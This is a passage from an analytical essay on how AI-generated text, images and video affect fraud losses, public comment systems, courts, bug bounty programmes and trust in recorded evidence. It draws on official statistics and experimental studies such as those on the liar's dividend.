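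Fake images and video have the clearest advantage over fake text when a company requires a picture or video. A bank may ask a new customer for a selfie or short video, and fake text can't pass that check. The foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts, as well as "selfie injections", which feed a prepared picture into the check in place of the camera's live view. The foreword gives no count of these attacks, and it was written by employees of BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection.

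Job interviews are another identity check. The FBI describes candidates on video whose lips don't match their speech, or who cough without any visible movement. Employment scams involving AI cost victims almost $13 million in 2025, but that figure probably understates the damage, because the impostor often wants access to the employer's computer network instead of quick money.

Fake photographs could also help people make false refund and insurance claims. A shop that refunds a broken vase based on a photograph is relying on how hard photographs used to be to fake. A customer can now generate a picture of a cracked vase in seconds, whereas a written complaint about the crack has always been easy to invent. Image generators could therefore make a large difference to each false claim, but none of the FBI's crime categories is specific to such claims, and a company that pays out may never learn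 that the picture was fake.

### What official figures show, and what they miss

In 2025, for the first time, the FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million out of a total of $20.9 billion.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
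| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. This supports the view that persuading victims over time makes more money than a single fake call, but the FBI doesn't divide the $632 million between fake celebrity videos and AI-written conversations. Many victims probably encountered both.

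Only 626 of 23,159 romance and confidence complaints mentioned AI, which is surely too low given that insiders described daily use of ChatGPT. Victims are more likely to discover fake voices and video than fake text. Someone who saw her boss on a call can ask him the next day and learn he wasn't there, but a person who received affectionate messages for two months has no way of knowing who or what wrote them. Complaint counts will therefore tend to overstate the role of voice and video relative to text.

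The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion in all investment losses demonstrates that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because plenty of scammers may not have used AI. Even when a complaint mentions AI, the victim might have lost her money without it.

British figures fit the idea that conversation matters more than impersonation. UK Finance, which represents the banks, reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025. Losses to fake chief executives, false invoices and impersonation scams fell to record lows, even though voice and video clones had become cheap. Purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. Investment fraud rose 40% to £221.5 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. UK Finance credits better prevention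 for the record lows, so fake executives may have become more convincing while banks got better at stopping the payments. The rise in purchase scams may have little to do with AI, because advertising a phone that doesn't exist takes little writing skill.

In Singapore, by contrast, losses to business email compromise almost tripled, from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million a year later. The police mention spoofed emails, hijacked accounts and "digital manipulation" without saying how much each contributed. With only 262 cases, a few large thefts could account for much of the increase.

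Scams in Singapore fell overall while AI improved. According to the police force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, cases dropped by 27.6% in 2025. They fell by another 14.4% in the first half of 2026. The police credit measures such as blocking phone lines and malicious websites and making technology companies act against impersonators. They may be claiming too much credit, but the decline shows that cheaper fakes don't always lead to more fraud, at least where a government makes it harder to reach victims.

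Figures from companies that sell detection need more caution. BioCatch says phishing attempts rose 140% in 2025 across nine British financial institutions, but this figure counts attempts rather than losses, and the rise may partly reflect better detection. Defrauded companies also have an interest in calling a fraud a deepfake, since falling for advanced technology looks less careless than falling for an email. UK Finance has its own interest, because it wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud.

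### One large video fraud against many text scams

A few cases can account for a large share of fraud losses. Four of Singapore's 51,501 scam cases in 2024 accounted for S$237.9 million, more than a fifth of all losses, according to the police force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). The police don't say that those four cases involved deepfakes, but the amounts show how a rare video fraud could cause as much loss as thousands of ordinary scams.

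The comparison below takes one call like Arup's, ten million personalised phishing emails, and a year of cryptocurrency investment fraud in the United States. It uses these inputs:

- **Video call:** the loss of $25.6 million is reported. The chance that the gang would have got the money by email alone is assumed to be one in ten.
- **Phishing:** the number of emails is assumed. The click rates of 10% with AI and 5% without are rounded from Czybik and colleagues. Heiding and colleagues supplied the other two inputs, both assumptions: 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft, and each theft yields $136.
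- **Investment fraud:** the loss of $7,228 million is reported. The share that would not have happened without AI-written text is assumed to be 1%.

| | Stolen with AI | Stolen without AI | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faked video call | $25.6 million | $2.6 million | $23 million |
| Ten million phishing emails | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| A year of cryptocurrency investment fraud | $7,228 million | $7,156 million | $72 million |

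On these assumptions, criminals would have to send about 144 million AI-written phishing emails to add as much loss as the one call. If only 0.6% of clicks led to a theft, they would have to send more than 560 million. Phishing is therefore a poor example of how cheap text could cause more loss than expensive video.

Long investment scams are a much better example because each victim loses a lot. The average investment fraud complaint to the FBI involved about $118,500, so 216 such victims lose as much as Arup did. If a model helped each of a thousand scammers win over one more victim a year, the added losses would be more than four times Arup's.

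The comparison sets a single call against a whole country's losses for a year, so the number of calls matters. The FBI links AI to $30 million of the business email compromise losses reported in the US in 2025, which is enough for only one theft the size of Arup's. If nine-tenths of that would not have been lost without fake voices and video, AI-written text would match it by causing just 0.4% of cryptocurrency investment losses. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, text would need to cause only about 4%. Nobody has measured how much of those losses AI causes, and face-swapped calls and fake celebrities would account for some of it. But scammers already take so much money through written conversation that even a slight improvement in it is worth a great deal to them.

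## What happens to institutions that relied on writing taking effort?

A scam message earns nothing unless it persuades someone, but a lawsuit or a report of a software flaw takes up the recipient's time even if it persuades nobody, because somebody has to read it to judge its merit. Courts, regulators, journals and software projects could accept writing from strangers partly because few strangers would spend hours producing it. Language models have removed much of that effort, and some of these institutions now receive more than they can comfortably handle. Much of the extra material is honest, though, and some of it is better than what people used to send.

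Fake text can harm courts and agencies without reaching a wide audience, so the argument that distribution is the bottleneck doesn't apply to them. A judge has to deal with any complaint a plaintiff files, and US federal agencies must consider every relevant comment on a proposed rule, as Max Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*. Fake pictures matter less here because these institutions receive most submissions in writing.

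Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to reject a bad submission, so that 80 of them fill a 40-hour week. If each takes five hours to write by hand, filling that week takes 400 hours of writing, or a week of full-time work by ten people. If a model writes each one in a minute, one sender can produce all 80 in 80 minutes, and can produce enough in a 40-hour week to occupy 30 reviewers. Eighty people who each send one mistaken submission in good faith would also fill a reviewer's week.

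### Comments and letters from nobody

Floods of fake comments are older than language models. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all websites alike. Simple programs produced most of them by swapping synonyms into templates. A one-sentence template with eight parts and three options for each can produce 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, but analysts could still recognise the template afterwards.

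Weiss tested whether a language model would remove that clue. In October 2019, he had a program write comments with the smallest version of GPT-2 and submit them to a federal consultation on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Over four days, the program submitted 1,001 of the 1,810 comments the consultation received, or 55%. Weiss then withdrew the generated comments. He also asked 108 people to distinguish some of these from other comments, and they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

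Officials are supposed to weigh arguments, not count comments, so a thousand comments that make the same point need only one answer. Invented evidence is harder to dismiss, and some of Weiss's comments described personal experience. The federal agency must reject a plan like Idaho's if it would not advance Medicaid's aims, so a few convincing stories about patients losing their coverage could matter more than the other thousand comments.

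Legislators have reason to count the letters they receive. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe a 2020 experiment in which they sent 32,398 emails on six political issues to about 7,200 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the others. Reply rates differed by only 2% overall. Legislators answered both kinds about equally often on gun control and health, but answered the AI emails somewhat less often on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the email, since an office may acknowledge everything it receives. Some legislators noticed mistakes that a current model would be much less likely to make, such as a "single father" called Rebecca.

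The best-documented recent case is less clear. In June 2025, the air-quality regulator for Greater Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to discourage gas-powered heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. It usually gets fewer than six comments on an item. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing letters, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five answered, and three said they knew nothing about the messages. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, 2026).

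Five answers are too few to show how many of the 20,000 emails were false. CiviClick said it had contacted more than half a million people to obtain them, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The vote would have gone the other way if two board members had switched sides, but the board had also heard objections from almost 40 local governments and a warning of legal action from a federal prosecutor. If the campaign used people's names without permission, as the fake net neutrality comments did, that was the deception, and it didn't require AI.

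### Citations to cases and papers that don't exist

In 2023, a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of rulings about such material. It held 712 rulings in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026, it held 2,334.

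The increase may have stopped. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. By late November he had logged only 117 for the fourth, though he will probably find more. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. But his database covers only material that a court discussed, so it omits fakes that nobody noticed.

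Most of these invented citations are probably careless mistakes. An invented precedent fails as soon as the other side looks it up, so a lawyer who knew it was fake would be taking a large risk for little gain. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, who may not know how to check. Professionals also make this mistake. In May 2026, Georgia's highest court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and overturned a trial judge's order in the same case. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI.

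One English case was closer to manipulation than carelessness. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would secure "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes it as one of at least 25 cases in 2026 in which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

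Invented references get into scientific papers, which, unlike court filings, have no opposing lawyer to check them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 non-existent ones were included in 2025 alone. Yin calls the estimate conservative. Journals and the preprint sites that post papers before peer review caught only a fraction of them. Invented references were especially common in papers whose wording suggested AI help and in those by small teams of early-career researchers.

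An invented reference in a published paper shows that neither the author nor the reviewers looked it up. The experiment may still be real, because a careless author might use a model only to tidy the bibliography. Reviewers who are short of time can also ask a model to write their report, so a paper might be published without anyone reading it closely.

### More lawsuits, most of them genuine

Invented citations are a small part of the extra work for courts. Americans without lawyers, excluding prisoners, filed an average of about 23,000 federal civil suits a year from 2005 to 2022, and 41,490 in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The figures come from Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, whose *Pro Se Automation* found that such suits rose to 16.8% of filings after years at about 11%.

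The rise in self-representation fits ChatGPT's release in late 2022, both in its timing and in the kind of suit involved. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) shows that self-representation rose most in suits that require a lot of drafting. Since 2019, cases in which at least one side had no lawyer have risen 62%, while cases in which every side had one have fallen 3%.

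AI may not explain all of the growth. The extra suits were about 45% of the 2025 total, but Shah and Levy detected AI-generated text in just over 18% of the 2026 complaints they sampled, according to Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*. Some people will have edited the text until it no longer looked machine-written, and a chatbot can encourage someone to sue without drafting the complaint, but other causes could also account for part of the gap.

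Whatever the cause, judges have more to do. Each court recorded 158% more documents and other entries in the first 180 days of these cases in 2025 than the pre-AI average. Opponents also have to pay lawyers to respond. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a law firm for employers that counted 49% more self-filed employment suits in 2025.

The people suing don't seem to be winning more often. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more authorities but were more likely to be dismissed, and that they came disproportionately from first-time filers. AI may have brought in people with weak cases who would previously have given up, rather than making any particular case weaker. Others will have had good cases but no money for a lawyer, and the old difficulty of writing a complaint was an injustice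 to them, so it would be a mistake to count every additional suit as damage.

### Bug reports that became true

Many software projects pay rewards, or "bug bounties", to outsiders who report security flaws. During 2025, curl, a data-transfer program that runs on most phones and computers, received many reports of flaws that didn't exist. The share of reports that its maintainers could confirm fell from about 15% to under 5%, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026).

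Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried several remedies. LWN reports that he required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, who could return under new names, and shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

By April, the false reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg wrote in his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. That share was three times as high as before, so people were reporting about six times as many real vulnerabilities.

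This made the workload worse. A maintainer can close a false report after checking it, but for a true one must write a patch, find out when the flaw arose and publish a warning. In a later post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg said that curl was getting more than one report a day, all written with some AI help, and that he was spending almost all his time on them. The project then refused all security reports from 1 July to 3 August. Stenberg says false reports had practically stopped, although Pinggy blames them for the closure.

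Users benefit when maintainers fix these flaws, especially since attackers could find them with the same tools. But finding flaws has become easier much faster than fixing them has. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that this led the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, to stop taking submissions in March 2026. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, a widely used programming tool that relied on the fund. heise's *Due to AI* reports that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments because of the number of AI reports.

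False reports haven't disappeared everywhere. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, saying that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. The programme's rewards started at $100 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). If a report costs ten cents to generate, sending junk is profitable as long as more than one in a thousand earns the minimum. Curl no longer offers rewards, which may partly explain why its reports improved. Better models must also have contributed, because maintainers of Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

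### What the defences cost honest writers

A fee would partly replace the lost effort as a deterrent. Suppose curl charged a $20 deposit for each report and returned it for every confirmed vulnerability. Someone who sent a thousand junk reports would lose $20,000. But at a confirmation rate of 15%, the average reporter would lose $17 per report, and curl no longer pays the volunteers who send them. Refunding the deposit for reports of ordinary bugs as well would be fairer. In court, a higher filing fee would fall hardest on people who sue without a lawyer because they can't afford one.

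Identity checks suit public comments better, since they would stop one person from posing as a thousand. They would also discourage workers from criticising an employer and patients from attaching their names to a medical history. A confirmation email is less intrusive, but few people may answer it, as the California regulator found, so an agency that discarded every unconfirmed comment could lose most of the genuine ones.

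Limits per person work against a single prolific sender if that sender can't open new accounts. They do little when thousands of people each send one document, as in the courts, where many AI-assisted complaints come from first-time filers. Judges can still restrict individuals who abuse the system, and some have imposed page limits on people who cited invented cases.

Screening out AI-written text would be the worst choice for honest users, even with a perfect detector. It would have rejected every recent report to curl, including the ones that led to fixes, along with complaints from people who use a chatbot because they write poor English or have no lawyer. Checking the claims makes more sense than checking who wrote them. Free Law Project, the American non-profit Hicks writes for, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. Software projects can ask for a working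 demonstration of a flaw, and AI has made such demonstrations much easier to produce. These checks catch fabrications with little effort, but a person still has to judge whether a real precedent supports the argument or a real bug is dangerous.

There is much less to check in an opinion. A letter opposing a fee on gas heaters is genuine if a real constituent holds that view, however little effort it took to write. Legislators used to treat the effort of writing as a sign of how much people cared. Kreps and Kriner suggest relying more on polls and town meetings, which are harder to fake. But a poll reaches only a sample, and someone who has time to send an email may be unable to attend a meeting because they work evenings.

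## Do fakes make people doubt real evidence?

People trusted recordings partly because forging one took effort, much as courts and journals relied on the effort of writing. Now that anyone can generate a passable fake, viewers have a reason to doubt real footage too. This is the best argument for ranking fake video as more harmful than fake text, because fake video could weaken the most reliable evidence people have about public events, whereas they already distrusted written accusations.

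Experiments so far give only limited support to the idea that fakes make people doubt real evidence. Politicians who falsely called a true story fake gained more support when the story was written than when it was on video, and their claims didn't measurably lower trust in the news. But the main experiments date from 2024 or earlier, when realistic fake video was much harder to make.

### What a recording could settle

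Most of what people know about public life comes from testimony, meaning what others tell them. The philosopher Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings help keep testimony honest, sometimes by exposing lies. Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

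Recordings also discourage people from lying even when nobody checks what they say, because speakers know a phone or camera may have caught the event. Rini thinks this effect matters more. In 2017, Donald Trump hinted that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. No tapes appeared, and many observers then found Comey more believable, since he had presumably told his story knowing a tape might contradict it.

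A written accusation rarely has this power. Some documents, such as a bank statement or an internal memo, come closer to a recording, and AI can help forge those too.

Rini fears a series of disputes in which a politician caught on tape calls the tape a deepfake. Experts would argue for days about lip movements, and most people would believe whichever side they already favoured. This could do harm even if nobody fell for a fake. After enough of these disputes, people might treat a recording like a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it, and liars would have less reason to fear being recorded.

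One objection is that photo editing has been easy for decades without making people doubt real evidence. Rini replies that moving footage grips people more than still pictures do, and that a forger can now also generate a second recording of the same event, which used to be strong confirmation for someone who distrusted the first.

### How much does a video prove?

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains the idea using Fallis's example of snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have distinctive colouring. Some harmless king snakes look much the same, and the more of them there are, the less anyone can learn from the colouring about whether a snake is dangerous.

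In the same way, a video's strength as evidence depends on how much likelier it is to exist if the event happened than if it didn't:

odds after the video = odds before × (chance of such a video if the event happened ÷ chance of such a video if it didn't).

Suppose a voter thinks, before seeing any evidence, that there is a 10% chance a politician took a bribe. The voter then sees either a video of the bribe or an anonymous written accusation. The figures below are invented.

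| Evidence | Chance it appears if guilty | Chance it appears if innocent | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, before deepfakes | 20% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Video, with deepfakes | 20% | 2% | 53% |
| Written accusation, before AI | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Written accusation, with AI | 40% | 40% | 10% |

In this example, deepfakes lower the video's credibility by 43 percentage points, while AI lowers the written accusation's by only eight, because the accusation was weak evidence to begin with. A guilty politician benefits from the video's lower credibility without having to deny anything. Still, the video remains far better evidence than the accusation was even before AI. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis warned that videos could become "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". On these figures, that would happen only if fakes of innocent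 politicians became several times more common than the example assumes.

How much fakes should make people doubt a video depends mainly on how likely someone is to fake that kind of event. Harris points out that the huge number of pornographic deepfakes gives us little reason to doubt a video of a politician's speech. Deepfakes of politicians also give us little reason to doubt a video of a friend, though there has been more reason to doubt such videos since 2022, because people now make fakes of classmates and relatives too.

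Harris also argues that evidence can become weaker once convincing fakes are possible, even if nobody has made one. If anybody could print perfect banknotes at home, a shopkeeper would have reason to doubt a note even if no forgery had turned up yet. So counting the political deepfakes in circulation, as researchers did after the 2024 elections, may understate how much reason people have to be suspicious.

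*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) accepts that deepfakes may cause more false alarms but doubts that the threat is serious. It too argues from animal behavior. Insects keep visiting flowers even when many are pollen-free mimics, as long as a wasted visit does them little harm and a real flower provides a lot of food. If the mimics are carnivorous plants, a few may be enough to keep the insects away. By the same reasoning, someone watching the news at home risks little by trusting most footage, but an employee asked on a video call to transfer $25 million risks too much by trusting the call.

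This makes a sudden collapse of trust in all video unlikely. But the article also lists what keeps signals honest in nature, including the difficulty of faking them, the resources faking takes and the punishment of cheats. Generators have greatly reduced the first two, so honesty depends more on punishment, which requires finding the forger.

### Did people ever trust photographs on their own?

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that people who learned from recordings did more than look at them: they relied on photographers, editors and publishers to follow certain rules, and on professions to punish those who broke them. Deepfakes break those rules, as do misleading edits and old clips with false captions. He therefore expects deepfakes to make video somewhat less reliable without changing what kind of evidence it is.

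His best support is historical. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, whose photographs appeared to show ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, the French photographer Eugène Appert produced pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and pasted the figures into photographs of real streets. Film-makers used toy boats to depict naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. Newspapers of the period routinely altered their photographs by hand.

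Trust in news photographs grew even though faking was widespread. Around the turn of the twentieth century, journalists started to treat faking as unprofessional, and newspaper photographers later did the same. This change did more to build trust than better ways of spotting retouched prints. If widespread faking were enough to destroy trust in photographs as evidence, it should have done so long before AI.

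Some of Habgood-Coote's other points are out of date, but the historical argument doesn't depend on them. In 2023, he could still say that making a deepfake took skill, a large set of pictures and a powerful computer, and that most of the results looked terrible.

Professional standards can preserve trust in a newspaper's footage, but they do less for people whom newspapers ignore, and many important recordings begin without an institution to vouch for them. In 2018, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it. She then released a recording from her phone, and he soon had to resign, although he said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his. Rini uses the case to show how a recording can settle a dispute that would otherwise be one person's word against another's. If the public believed only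 recordings that a trusted organisation had checked, someone like this reporter would first have to persuade an organisation to check hers. A bystander who films a police officer hitting someone would be in an even weaker position.

### Does crying "fake" work?

The liar's dividend is the benefit liars get from dismissing true evidence as fake. In a passage that Rini quotes, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron expected this benefit to grow as the public learned about deepfakes. A public warning that helps viewers resist a false video may therefore also help a guilty politician discredit a true one.

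Calling real evidence fake doesn't require AI. In 2017, the American mayor Jim Fouts called tapes of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. The same year, Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by talking about fake photographs. AI can therefore account for only part of the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some people watched the video and others read a transcript. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented one calling the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other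 blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| False claim | Transcript, 2021 | Transcript, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

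The gains against written reports were large enough to matter in politics. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read the transcript and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician. The share was 32% to 34% among those who saw a false claim of fakery. These claims had no clear benefit against video in three of the four tests.

In these results, liars could discredit written reports but found video the hardest to explain away. This is nearly the opposite of what people usually fear. If people still respond this way, video remains a better check on politicians than articles are.

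The difference between text and video may be smaller than it looks. In the 2021 experiment, it was only just statistically significant. The politicians' statements also differed slightly, because a politician facing a video had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, while one facing a transcript only had to deny the story. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the denial may have sounded more plausible. They also removed most signs of which news organisation had reported the scandal. A transcript without a source is easy to doubt, and a newspaper investigation with documents and named witnesses might have been much harder to dismiss.

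It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend depends on fakes being common. In a separate experiment with written scandals, calling the story misinformation worked better than apologising, but Schiff and colleagues describe it only as at least as effective as a simple denial, which politicians could use long before deepfakes. The misinformation claims also didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people may have backed the politician while still thinking the story was true.

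The one success against video came in November 2022, just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. The share of participants who hadn't heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in early 2021 to 8%. If greater awareness explains the success, the tactic should work better today. But the two experiments also recruited people from different online panels, so comparing them can't establish why the results differed.

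### The experiment in which video gave way

Grohmann, Halle and Appel report a more worrying result in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024, they showed a German sample of 182 people genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Some then read a statement from the politician calling the video a deepfake, and others read an apology.

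| Average rating from 1 to 7 | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, first politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership, second politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, first politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, second politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

Lying therefore gained the politicians more than a point for leadership and made people more suspicious of a real video. This contradicts the American experiments less directly than it seems to, because Schiff and colleagues compared crying "fake" with saying nothing and never tested an apology as a response to video. Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology but didn't test silence.

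An apology for being drunk at work probably lowered people's opinion of the politician, because it confirmed the accusation. It also told viewers that the video was real. Every group saw a statement, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the lie and how much from the confession. The researchers estimate that only about a sixth of the leadership advantage came through greater suspicion of the video. Both sets of results would be right if falsely calling the video a deepfake is little better than silence but much better than confessing, which is possible.

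Other differences favoured the liar in the German experiment. The participants, most of them students, didn't know the politicians, whereas about half of the American videos were somewhat familiar to their viewers. The type of scandal may matter too. Bad editing can produce slurred speech, as the slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi showed, so a claim of tampering is unusually plausible for such footage. A politician filmed making a clear racist remark would find it harder to convince people that the video was fake.

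The German result suggests that politicians' incentives have changed. Grohmann and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with an apology because apologizing was the customary response to video of misconduct when denying the footage wasn't realistic. If viewers now find "that's a deepfake" even half believable, a politician without party loyalists still has a reason to try it. A larger experiment would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty if it tested silence, plain denial, an apology and a deepfake claim in response to both video and a well-sourced article.

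### Real footage that people called fake

Politicians are already trying to dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that photos of crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. In September 2025, he said that a video of a bag being thrown from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just blame AI. In the same week, Venezuela's communications minister suggested that American footage of a deadly strike on a boat was made with AI.

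None of these examples shows that the claim of fakery succeeded. The crowd pictures were easy to confirm because thousands of people had been at the rallies, and the White House had undermined Trump's explanation in advance. Such a claim should work best when there is only one recording and its owner has a motive to lie. The strike is closer to that case, since few independent witnesses could have seen it and governments controlled most of the information.

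Honest mistakes about real footage can also do harm. In late 2018, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents thought the government had faked it to hide his death. According to Rini, the video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. To suspect a deepfake, people only had to know that one was possible and distrust the government enough to think it would use one.

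A politician can also dismiss a real leaked email by saying that an opponent used a chatbot to write it, just as politicians have long dismissed articles as "fake news". The public probably loses less this way, because an email without a confirmed source was already weak evidence. But Schiff and colleagues' results suggest that the accusation is more likely to work against text than against video. The total harm depends on both how much the evidence was worth and how easily a liar can discredit it.

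### Do people stop trusting the news?

Chesney and Citron's prediction concerns people who deny particular recordings. A broader fear is that people who see enough fakes will give up on the news altogether. The evidence for this is weaker, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

In an experiment published in 2020, 2,005 people in Britain watched a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. One group saw a four-second clip and another a 26-second clip, neither of which revealed that the video was fake. A third group saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying Obama's voice. All three groups were then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult.

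| Version | Said yes | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Four-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the explanation | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The deceptive clips didn't make more people believe the insult was real, but they left more people unsure. Those who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. People often take this as evidence that deepfakes erode trust, and in principle it supports Rini's worry about doubt more than the usual worry about deception.

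The effect on trust was tiny, however. The researchers estimated that the deceptive clips, by increasing uncertainty, lowered trust by about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and they found no other effect on trust. The effect could add up over many exposures, but one experiment can't show whether it does. The comparison group had also watched a lesson about deepfakes, which may have reassured them. Participants were asked whether Obama had *ever* used the insult, so some cautious people may have answered "don't know" because they couldn't rule out a private conversation.

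False accusations of fakery also seem to do little damage to general trust. Schiff and colleagues found no consistent fall in trust in the media across their experiments, and Grohmann and colleagues found none either. In the German experiment, people who thought the video was manipulated did trust the media less. But this was only a correlation, and people who already distrust the media may be quicker to suspect a video.

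In a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, some readers were shown how hard it can be to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. These readers then reported less trust in the news, including in the *Süddeutsche*. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by about 2.5% over the following days, and after five months slightly more of them were still subscribers than among the other readers.

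A reader can trust everything a little less and still value a careful newspaper more, because she can't spot the fakes among other sources herself. This supports Habgood-Coote's view that people rely on institutions to make pictures trustworthy. But people who don't already read a newspaper they trust may react to learning that they can't spot fakes by believing nothing, or by believing whichever account shares their politics.

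Lower trust is not necessarily harmful. Someone who becomes more sceptical of anonymous war footage on social media has probably improved their judgement. It does harm when people doubt true reports as readily as false ones. Researchers can't tell these two kinds of doubt apart by asking about trust in "the media", so they also need to test whether people can still recognise genuine footage and whether they act on it.

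### What courts do with a suspect recording

Courts have long dealt with evidence that might be false, because witnesses lie. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) conclude that fakes no expert or program could distinguish from real recordings would pose much the same problem for judges and juries as dishonest witnesses do, and as doctored photographs did in the early twentieth century. Each side can ask who made the recording, how it reached the court, and whether it fits the other evidence. They expect that jurors will learn to stop assuming recordings are real, and that human judgement will matter more.

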